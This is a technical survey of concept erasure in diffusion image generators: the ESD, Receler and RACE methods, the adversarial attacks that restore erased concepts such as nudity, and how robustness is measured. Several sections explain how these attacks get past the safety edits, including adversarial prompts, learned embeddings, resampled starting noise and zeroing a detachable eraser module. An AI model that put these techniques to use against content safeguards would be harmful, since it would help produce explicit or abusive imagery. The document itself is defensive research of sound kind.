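# Adversarially robust concept erasure for diffusion models

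## How concepts are erased from image generators, and how recovery is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. Concept erasure changes the model's weights after training so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a kind of object. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a model whose code and weights anyone can download, and most of it dates from 2023 or later.

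Researchers edit the weights because the older remedies are either easy to undo or take a lot of computing. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, which introduced the field's standard method. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against explicit images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce offensive pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and still found them in 417 from version 2.0.

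Their alternative was a short fine-tuning run that needs only the name of the concept. They wrote that erasure of this kind "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Other researchers soon showed otherwise by searching for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that make an erased model produce the erased concept again. Adversarially robust erasure runs such a search during training and trains the edit to withstand the inputs it finds. Research groups disagree about which part of the model to harden, and they base their arguments on what each part does.

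### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent image, and can expand it again. In Stable Diffusion 1.x the latent has an eighth of the picture's height and width, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 with four numbers at each point. The denoiser, a U-Net, removes noise entirely on this grid, and the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels only after the denoiser's last step.

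The text is processed separately, in steps that *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes. Software first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each its index in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then maps each index to a vector, the token embedding. The text encoder turns the whole sequence of token embeddings into a new sequence of vectors, the conditioning embedding, which steers the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the text encoder comes from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

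The conditioning embedding acts on the image through the cross-attention layers of the denoiser. Each of these layers computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,c,\quad V=W_V\,c$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the features of the noisy latent image at step $t$, $c$ for the conditioning embedding, $d$ for the length of the vectors and the three $W$ for learned matrices. Every location in the image has a query, and every token has a key and a value. The layer compares a location's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. A location whose query fits the key for "church" therefore receives mostly the value for "church".

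Much of the later argument depends on the difference between token embeddings and conditioning embeddings. Each token has one fixed token embedding, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank robbery". The text encoder mixes in other words of the prompt to produce the conditioning embedding, so the two phrases yield different vectors. Papers use "text embedding" for either one; *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) uses it to mean the output of the text encoder.

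Someone who can only type prompts is limited to the token embeddings already in the table, but someone who has the weights can add new ones. Gal and colleagues learned a new token embedding for a toy or a style from three to five pictures, without changing any of the model's weights. Others later used the same technique to attack erased models. An edit to the text encoder changes the conditioning embedding that any token embedding leads to, but it has no effect on a conditioning embedding fed straight into the denoiser.

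### Denoising, guidance and the erasure loss

Training a denoiser means taking the latent $z$ of a picture, adding random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on the time step $t$, and penalising the network for errors in predicting that noise:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is the noise that a denoiser with weights $\theta$ predicts in the noisy latent $z_t$ at timestep $t$, given the conditioning embedding $c$. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the denoiser predicts.

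The erasure method borrows a device from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

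The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, which we can call the "concept direction". With $\alpha=1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's influence.

Bayes' rule explains why this difference should point towards the concept. The ratio of $p(z_t|c)$ to $p(z_t)$ is proportional to $p(c|z_t)$, the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to the label $c$ given the noisy image $z_t$. If the predictions were exact, the concept direction would be the gradient of $\log p(c|z_t)$ times a negative constant, and removing noise along it would make the image more recognisable as $c$. Ho and Salimans caution that, for real networks, the difference between two outputs need not be the gradient of any classifier.

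Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, reverses the sign of the guidance and trains the result into the weights. They start from the distribution they would like the edited model to have,

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

in which $\theta^*$ are the weights of the original model. An image loses probability according to how strongly the original model associates it with $c$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and using Bayes' rule to rewrite $P(c|x)$, gives a target for the noise prediction. The loss is the squared distance to that target:

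$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The first term, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, is the edited model's prediction when the prompt names the concept, and it is the only term that training can change. The second term, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)$, is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model with no prompt. The target subtracts $\eta$ times the concept direction, also computed with the frozen copy, from this unconditional prediction. Setting $\eta$ to 0 would make the concept's name behave like an empty prompt. With the usual value of 1, the target is $2\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)$, which is as far from the unconditional prediction as the original model's prediction for the concept,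 but on the opposite side.

The procedure needs no training images. At each step, the partly edited model generates a partly denoised latent from the prompt $c$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt and once without. The optimiser then updates $\theta$ to move the edited model's prediction towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 steps, using one latent per step.

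They also found that the result depends on which weights are trained. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, which they call "a gateway to the prompt". Erasing Van Gogh this way removes his style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters mostly unaffected. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoiser and erases a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They recommend it for nudity, but when used on Van Gogh it also removed parts of his style from pictures in the style of other artists. On their project page, they report that completely erasing whole object classes and some styles interferes with other concepts.

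ESD is still a common baseline. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) both use it. The baselines in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) include a method that adapts the ESD loss to flow-matching models, which are newer generators that predict a velocity instead of noise.

### Why erasing one prompt leaves gaps

The ESD loss averages over noise and time steps but not over prompts, so it constrains the edited model at only one value of $c$. The denoiser accepts any array of the right shape in place of $c$, and before the edit, many of these arrays produced pictures of the same concept. Some encode synonyms or descriptions that avoid the word, and others correspond to no text. Fine-tuning changes the model's output for these arrays only as far as the change at $c$ spreads to them.

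*CRCE* (2025) lists this as one of ESD's main limitations, because ESD removes the named concept without accounting for concepts related in meaning. Kim and colleagues make the same point geometrically, saying that embeddings near the one targeted in training can still produce the concept.

They tested an ESD model with nudity erased on 142 nudity-related prompts from I2P. The model produced nudity for 14% of the prompts as written and for 80% after the attack UnlearnDiffAtk altered them. The rate rose from 4% to 36% for a model with Van Gogh's style erased, and from 4% to 16% for one with golf balls erased. Each model's weights were the same in both tests, so testing with ordinary prompts badly overstated how much the edit removed. The size of the error varied a good deal between concepts, for reasons that can't be determined from these figures.

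### Erasure as a two-player problem

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, and the defender trains on the changed pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, carry the scheme over to erasure as a problem on two levels:

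$$\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')$$

The inner level is the attack. With the weights fixed, it searches near the concept's own prompt for the input that best restores the concept. Zhang and colleagues measure this by

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

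which is small when the edited model, given $c'$, predicts the same noise as the original model did for the concept. The outer level is the erasure. With $c^*$ fixed, it updates the weights on an erasure loss such as ESD's, evaluated at $c^*$. Then the inner attack starts again, because an input that worked against the old weights may fail against the new ones. In the classical version the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the defender's. The two-level form drops that requirement, so each side can have the loss that suits it. Many methods add a term that holds the model to its original behaviour on a retain set, a list of prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

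The inner attack is a gradient search. Write the altered input as $c+\delta$. The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), picks a random start $\delta_0$ and makes a single move:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta,c+\delta_0)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction in which each coordinate should move, so every coordinate moves by the same amount $\alpha$. A multi-step search takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If it also moves $\delta$ back into a permitted range whenever $\delta$ leaves it, the method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A single step works well only where the loss is nearly linear between the start and end points. Multiple steps can follow a curved loss surface and usually find a stronger attack, but Zhang and colleagues note that a $K$-step search takes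 nearly $K$ times as long as ordinary training.

The perturbation $\delta$ can change either the token embeddings, in which case the search passes through the text encoder, or the conditioning embedding directly.

An erased model's resistance to the inner attack it was trained against is weak evidence that it will resist other attacks, and adversarially trained models do still fail against some of them. A fairer test uses a held-out attack, meaning one not used in training. An attack can be more or less held out, depending on how much it resembles the training attack. Zhang and colleagues prefer to test with UnlearnDiffAtk because its loss differs from the one they train on, whereas P4D, another published attack, uses the same loss as their inner attack.

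### Attack success rate, FID and CLIP score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked prompts for which a classifier finds the erased concept in the output. For $N$ attacked prompts $\tilde y_i$,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,f(\text{image from }\tilde y_i)=\text{erased concept}\,\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement holds and 0 when it does not. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the same kinds of classifier: NudeNet, a nudity detector, for explicit images; a vision transformer fine-tuned on paintings for styles; and the image-recognition network ResNet-50 for objects. Whatever these classifiers miss or wrongly flag goes into the ASR unnoticed.

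Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 142 prompts. The ASR is 30/142, or 21.1%. (Zhang and colleagues report 21.13% for their own model against UnlearnDiffAtk, which is exactly this fraction.) The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.211\times0.789}{142}}\approx0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 28%. If two methods both score near 21%, each on its own 142 prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of almost 5 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be chance. Running both methods on the same prompts and comparing them one by one gives a sharper test, but that takes the individual results. Object erasure usually has even less behind it. With the 50 prompts per object that Zhang and colleagues use, an ASR of 6% means three successes, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 16%.

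This error covers only the choice of prompts. Kim and colleagues report 80% for UnlearnDiffAtk against an ESD model with nudity erased, while Zhang and colleagues report 73.24%. Both took their prompts from I2P, so the gap of about seven points presumably comes at least partly from something else, such as the erased model's training run or the attack settings. It is safer to compare figures within one paper's table than across papers.

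An ASR also needs a measure of utility beside it, because a model that generates nothing recognisable would score a perfect zero. The usual choices are FID and CLIP score. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, normally the model's output and real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of features, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors are from their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

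$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better. Even the original model's pictures differ from photographs, so an erased model's score is best compared with the original's, which is 16.70 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. In a few of those tests an erased model scores slightly better than the original, at 16.31 in one case, so differences of a few tenths mean little. The score also depends on the number of images generated, which is 10,000 for Zhang and colleagues and 5,000 for Kim and colleagues.

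CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so a higher score means a closer match. Zhang and colleagues report 0.311 for the unedited model, while Kim and colleagues report scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The scales probably differ because the original definition multiplies the cosine by 2.5.

Useful and useless models differ little in CLIP score, so a drop of 0.02 is a noticeable loss. When Zhang and colleagues tested EraseDiff, an erasure method, on nudity, the ASR was 2.11%, which would be an excellent result if read alone. But the FID was 233.31, and the model generated much the same picture whatever the prompt. Its CLIP score was still 0.180, only about 0.13 below that of an intact model.

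### What the attacker may alter

Attacks differ most in the point at which the attacker can intervene:

- the text of the prompt;
- the token embeddings, which the attacker can set to values that no word has;
- the conditioning embedding, which bypasses the text encoder;
- the latent image, where the attacker replaces the random starting noise with something chosen;
- the weights, which the attacker trains further.

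A hosted service that accepts only prompts exposes only the text, while a model that anyone can download exposes all five. Attackers have more freedom with token embeddings than with text, and more still with the conditioning embedding. Every prompt corresponds to some sequence of token embeddings, but most such sequences correspond to no prompt. Likewise, every sequence of token embeddings produces a conditioning embedding, but most conditioning embeddings come from no such sequence. A defence that held against every possible conditioning embedding would therefore hold against every prompt, but a defence that holds against every prompt may still fail against embeddings.

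Attacks with the same point of entry can differ in what the attacker may inspect. White-box attacks use gradients from the denoiser, while black-box attacks do not. The five attacks that recur in this literature are classified below.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What the search uses |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Text | Gradients of the erased model, with no second model as a guide |
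| P4D (Prompting4Debugging) | Text | Gradients of the erased model, with an unedited denoiser as a guide |
| PEZ (from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*) | Text | CLIP's measure of similarity to a target image |
| Ring-A-Bell | Text | A text encoder, without access to the erased model |
| Embedding inversion (CCE, *Circumventing Concept Erasure*) | Token embedding | Example images of the concept and gradients of the erased model |

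An erasure can look sound under one attack and not under another. On the ESD model with nudity erased, Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 80% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 75% for P4D, both white-box attacks. The rate for PEZ, a black-box attack, was 8%, lower than the 14% for unaltered prompts.

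## The case for small added modules trained against learned prompts

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), posted in November 2023 and published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, was an early response to these attacks. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adds a small module, the eraser, inside the denoiser. The eraser learns to remove one concept while it is trained against an inner attack designed to bring that concept back.

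They objected to earlier methods on two grounds. ESD and Ablating, a method that redirects a concept to a broader one ("grumpy cat" to "cat"), retrain much of the model's weights, which in their view inevitably harms its other abilities. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, so it cuts the link between particular words and the image. A model that no longer responds to "car" may still draw a jeep when asked for one. The output of a cross-attention layer already describes the image, so a module placed there could in principle react to a car whichever word prompted it.

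### The eraser

The eraser is a pair of linear layers after each cross-attention layer. The first compresses the features at each location to 128 numbers, and the second expands them to their original size. The denoiser then adds the result to what cross-attention put out:

$$h^l\;\rightarrow\;h^l+o^l,\qquad o^l=E^l(h^l)$$

Here $h^l$ is the output of cross-attention layer $l$ and $o^l$ is the eraser's correction to it. Where the correction is zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

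Huang and colleagues report that the eraser has 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net, which agrees with a rough count. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, with feature vectors of length 320, 640 or 1,280. At these sizes, the added layers hold about 3.2 million parameters, compared with roughly 860 million in the U-Net.

### One round of training

The eraser first learns to remove the concept when the prompt names it, using the ESD loss with the usual $\eta$ of 1. The original denoiser with the eraser attached produces the prediction $\epsilon_{\theta^*,E}$, and training changes only the eraser's weights.

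This loss alone would let the eraser alter the whole image. Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on whatever it does outside the region where the concept appears, and they find that region with the model's own attention maps. As the original denoiser processes the concept's prompt, each location gives some weight to the tokens that name the concept. The method averages these weights over the layers that work at a quarter of the latent's height and width, which for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels means a grid of 16 by 16. Locations with an average of at least 0.1 get a 1 in the mask $M$, and all others get a 0. After resizing the mask to fit each layer (written $\tilde M$), the method computes

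$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\lVert o^l\odot(1-\tilde M)\right\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The factor $1-\tilde M$ is zero inside the region, so the eraser can change the concept freely but pays for every change to the background.

Receler's mask takes the place of the retain set used in other methods. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), a study of backdoor attacks on erasure, notes that Receler uses no explicit list of concepts to preserve. Every training prompt is about the erased concept, so the eraser is never trained on unrelated ones. The method assumes that an eraser trained to leave the background unchanged will also leave a picture unchanged when the concept is absent. The penalty for changing the background had a weight of 0.1 for objects, 1.0 for a group of inappropriate concepts and 0.01 for nudity.

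Next comes the inner attack. With the eraser fixed, the optimiser learns 16 vectors, $e_{\text{adv}}$, which it appends to the embedding of the concept's name:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*,E}(z_t,t,[c;e_{\text{adv}}])-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The loss has the same form as the attack loss of Zhang and colleagues, and the vectors can take values that match no word. After 50 search steps, the method fixes the vectors and trains the eraser to remove the concept from the images the resulting prompts produce. It then continues to alternate between search and training.

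### What the original experiments found

For objects, Huang and colleagues trained ten models per method, each with one class of the CIFAR-10 image dataset erased. They tested each model with the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class, and then with 50 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, many of which never name the object. One paraphrase for "airplane" describes a stealth bomber over a desert. They generated 150 images per class in each test and used GroundingDINO, an object detector, to check them for the erased object.

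They also trained models to erase either nudity or a group of concepts such as hate and violence, then attacked these models with P4D and Ring-A-Bell. The figures below give the percentage of images in which a detector still found the erased concept.

| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, plain prompts | 17.1 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Objects, paraphrases | 39.9 | 42.4 | 17.6 |
| Objects, P4D | 48.1 | 53.8 | 13.7 |
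| Nudity, P4D | 54.3 | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 55.8 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 86.0 | 76.8 | 59.2 |

The three methods perform similarly on plain prompts but very differently on paraphrases, which fits the argument about cars and jeeps. Ablating and Forget-Me-Not, which lowers the attention paid to the concept's tokens, hardly erased the objects. The detector still found them in about 80% of images generated from paraphrases.

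Receler's averages hide large differences between concepts. Paraphrases brought back cats in 0.7% of images but automobiles in 62.0%, and the automobile eraser failed even on 46.7% of plain prompts. Violence came back in more than half the images from Ring-A-Bell's prompts. The 1.1% for nudity rests on few prompts. The percentages for all six methods in that test are consistent with a set of 95 prompts, so 1.1% would be a single success and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 or 6%. The P4D results are weaker evidence of robustness because P4D searches for prompts by matching the original model's noise prediction, as Receler's inner attack does. Even so, P4D succeeded on nearly a third of the nudity prompts.

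On I2P's ordinary prompts, the nudity detector counted 115 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for the unedited model, 139 for ESD and 179 for UCE. The model with the wider group of concepts erased still produced inappropriate images for 27.0% of I2P prompts, down from 48.9%.

Huang and colleagues also prompted each object model for the nine classes it should have kept. The detector found the requested object in 82.1% of Receler's images, compared with 87.9% for the unedited model, 81.6% for UCE and 75.9% for ESD. Receler thus preserved other objects clearly better than ESD and about as well as UCE. The loss was largest for the model with dogs erased, where detection fell from 87.4% to 74.7%. The nudity eraser did almost no damage to images generated from COCO photo captions. Its FID was 14.10, against 14.27 for the original model, and its CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) was 31.02,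 against 31.32.

### Which parts of the method matter

Huang and colleagues repeated the object experiment with parts of the method removed.

| What they trained | Erased object found, paraphrases (%) | Other objects found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the denoiser's weights, erasing loss only | 39.4 | 75.2 |
| Eraser, erasing loss only | 34.9 | 77.4 |
| Eraser with mask penalty | 26.3 | 79.8 |
| Eraser with adversarial prompts | 20.9 | 76.2 |
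| Eraser with both | 17.6 | 82.1 |

Moving the edit from the full weights into a small module helped only a little, by 4.5 points on paraphrases and 2.2 on other objects. Training against adversarial prompts added another 14 points of robustness but lost 1.2 points on other objects. The mask penalty is meant to protect the rest of the picture, but it also improved robustness, perhaps because an eraser that can't change the background has to learn what the object looks like. The experiment didn't test adversarial prompts with all the weights trainable, so it can't establish that the module has to be small.

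The 17.6% probably makes the defence look somewhat better than it is. Huang and colleagues tried inner attacks of 10, 50 and 100 steps, measured the results on the same kind of paraphrased prompts, and got 24.9%, 17.6% and 23.3%. They then used 50 steps for all their experiments. A longer attack should not make the defence worse, so some of the difference may be chance. All three results are still far better than ESD's 39.9%.

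### Easy to attach, easy to remove

The strongest argument for the design is practical. The edit is a small file (3.2 million parameters, or about 13 MB at 32 bits each) that an operator can attach, remove or replace without changing the model it protects. The operator can also adjust its strength by multiplying the eraser's output by a constant. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, doubling the output removed a bird that the eraser had missed but also turned a piece of wood into a fence.

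Separately trained erasers can also work together if the denoiser averages their outputs. Huang and colleagues supported this with example pictures but gave no success rates. One risk of averaging is that when two erasers are attached and only one of their concepts is present, the active eraser works at half strength. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2024) also pursues a portable edit. It shrinks the adapter's inner dimension from 128 to one and studies how well the adapter transfers without new training.

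The main objection to a detachable eraser is that anyone who holds the weights can undo the erasure without any search or training, because multiplying the eraser's output by zero restores the original model exactly. An edit spread through the model's own weights can't be undone this way. The weakness makes little practical difference for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because anyone can download the unedited version anyway, but it matters for a developer who wants to publish a new model only in its erased form.

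Users of a hosted service, by contrast, send prompts and receive pictures, so they can't reach the module. In the benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2025), Receler held up well under embedding inversion when attackers couldn't inspect the erased model. When they had to learn the new embedding on the original model and then use it on the erased one, the concept appeared in 12.4% of Receler's images, compared with 41.2% of ESD's and 35.7% of UCE's. When they could learn the embedding on the erased model itself, the figures rose to 56.0% for Receler, 91.1% for ESD and 90.4% for UCE. Receler's figure with text prompts was 15.0%.

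### Later tests of the eraser

An attacker is more likely to reach a hosted model through ordinary text than through a learned embedding. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) had language models write misspellings and indirect descriptions of an erased concept, without access to the erased model's gradients. They tested these prompts on a Receler model with Van Gogh's style erased and counted how often CLIP chose that style over ten similar concepts. Some of the prompts produced about 60 to 80% more such choices than the plain prompt did. CLIP had to pick one of the options, so a picture that only loosely resembled Van Gogh's style could count as a success. Still, the test used only reworded prompts, and resistance to rewording was Receler's main selling point in 2023.

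*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested Receler and six other methods on 33 concepts, with about 10,000 prompts for each. The original evaluation used 50 per object. No method was best on every measure.

Newer small modules also resist some attacks well, according to their developers' figures. *UnHype* (2026), which uses a second network to generate the added weights, reports that after nudity was erased, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in none of 95 attempts and Ring-A-Bell in one of 95. The Ring-A-Bell rate matches Receler's 1.1%, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because *UnHype* reports a 35.79% success rate for Ring-A-Bell against ESD, about 20 points below the rate Huang and colleagues obtained.

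Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, found that erased models can fail even without an adversarial prompt. They reran prompts for which an erased model had produced nothing forbidden, changing only the random starting noise. The erased concept returned in up to 55% of the new images, depending on the method. They argue that methods like Receler are generally vulnerable because training draws the starting noise at random. Receler's inner attack searches only over prompts. A user of a hosted model may get new starting noise by resubmitting the same prompt.

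## The case for retraining the denoiser against adversarial embeddings

Receler's eraser is a separate module, and removing it leaves a denoiser that is fully able to draw the erased concept. Retraining the denoiser itself leaves no module to remove. If the retrained denoiser no longer drew the concept for any conditioning embedding, no prompt could bring the concept back. But training can use only a few of the embeddings that the denoiser accepts. RACE (2024) trains on embeddings close to the one for the concept's name. STEREO (2025) searches without that restriction for embeddings that bring the concept back.

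### An attack cheap enough to train against

Kim and colleagues designed RACE (Robust Adversarial Concept Erase) as an addition to existing erasure methods, objecting that Receler's adversarial training works only with its own eraser. In their experiments, they further train a model that ESD has already edited. Every training step includes an inner attack, so the attack has to be fast. Earlier attacks were too slow to repeat thousands of times because they searched over many timesteps of the denoising process.

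Their shortcut comes from *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), which showed that a text-to-image model can also label pictures. A denoiser predicts noise more accurately when the caption fits the picture. To classify a picture, one can therefore add noise to it, have the denoiser predict that noise once with each candidate label, and choose the label with the smallest error. In the paper's tests with Stable Diffusion 2.0, this method worked better than a classifier trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion generated.

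The justification is Bayes' rule. If all labels $c_i$ are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a label given the picture $x$ is proportional to $p(x|c_i)$, the probability of the picture given the label. A diffusion model can't compute that quantity exactly, but its training loss provides a bound on the logarithm. Putting the bound in its place gives

$$p(c_i\,|\,x)\approx\frac{\exp\left\{-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_i)\rVert^2\right\}}{\sum_j\exp\left\{-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_j)\rVert^2\right\}}$$

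An attacker can run this classifier backwards, by fixing a picture of the erased concept and searching for the embedding that gives the smallest error. Embedding inversion does exactly that, averaging the error over all timesteps. But choosing between labels requires only their order, not the exact size of each error, and Kim and colleagues note that the classifier can work from a single timestep. They therefore tried a single timestep for the attack as well:

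$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 0.1}\ \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent of a picture that shows the concept, and $c$ is the conditioning embedding of the concept's name. No number in the embedding may change by more than the bound, ε = 0.1. The search uses projected gradient descent, with ten steps of 0.025 from a random starting point inside the bound.

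They tested the attack on an ESD model with nudity erased. The model denoised normally down to a chosen timestep, the attack computed $\delta$ there, and the model used $c+\delta$ for the remaining steps. They repeated this at intervals of 100 across the 1,000 timesteps. The concept came back, and above timestep 500 the success rate rose with the timestep. This may be because high timesteps come early in generation, when the latent is mostly noise, so the altered embedding has more steps left in which to act. The denoiser also receives the same conditioning embedding at every step, so a change found at one step can still work at the others.

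In the runs Kim and colleagues used to choose the settings, the attack succeeded on 96% of prompts for nudity, 88% for Van Gogh and 68% for parachutes. Using twenty steps instead of ten changed these rates by at most 8 percentage points. Doubling the bound to 0.2 raised the parachute rate to 88%, but they kept it at 0.1 because they expected a stronger attack to harm the pictures.

Attacks that use a single timestep are weaker, according to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025). The researchers attacked three partly erased ESD models with ten optimisation steps each, varied how many random samples (each a timestep and some noise) the search used, and measured how well the resulting pictures matched the erased concept. The average CLIP score, multiplied by 100, was 26.22 with 100 samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one, the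 number RACE's attack uses. The single-sample attack therefore finds embeddings that restore the concept less fully, and a model trained on them may remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

### Training on what the attack finds

RACE draws a new random timestep for each training step, generates a partly denoised latent from the concept's prompt and runs the attack on it. It then updates the denoiser's weights to lower

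$$L_{\text{RACE}}=\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c+\delta)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

This is the ESD loss, except that the model being trained receives the perturbed embedding $c+\delta$ while the frozen original still receives $c$. Every embedding within the bound therefore has the target that ESD sets for the concept's name. Training lasts 3,000 steps for styles and explicit concepts, and 2,000 for objects.

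Kim and colleagues also tried replacing $c$ with $c+\delta$ everywhere in the loss. The model then produced nudity for 8% of the unaltered I2P prompts, compared with 5% for the version above, and its FID was 33.12 instead of 25.16. They don't analyse the difference in detail, but a likely reason is that the attack finds $\delta$ using the edited model, so the original model may associate $c+\delta$ with things other than nudity. A target computed from the original model's output would then suppress those things too.

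The table gives the success rates of two white-box attacks, in percent, before and after the extra training.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD | UnlearnDiffAtk, RACE | P4D, ESD | P4D, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 80 | 47 | 75 | 49 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36 | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Churches | 68 | 38 | 58 | 26 |
| Parachutes | 60 | 38 | 48 | 24 |
| Golf balls | 16 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| Violence | 79 | 68 | 84 | 75 |
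| Illegal acts | 85 | 80 | 89 | 85 |

RACE clearly helps for nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes, though it somewhat reduces image quality for all except Van Gogh. The 33-point improvement for nudity is about six times its standard error, but an attacker still succeeds on almost half the nudity prompts.

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) describes RACE's inner attack as the UnlearnDiffAtk framework with faster optimisation, so UnlearnDiffAtk isn't a fully held-out attack here. The two do differ in that UnlearnDiffAtk alters text and RACE's attack alters the conditioning embedding. P4D uses a different loss, and its success rates fell by similar amounts, so the gain in robustness doesn't seem to depend on the loss that RACE trained against.

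### Why broad concepts gain least

The results for violence and illegal acts are much weaker. The test for illegal acts used 98 prompts, so a difference of 5 points is about five prompts and could easily be chance. The difference for violence was 11 points on 101 prompts, which is a little less than two standard errors.

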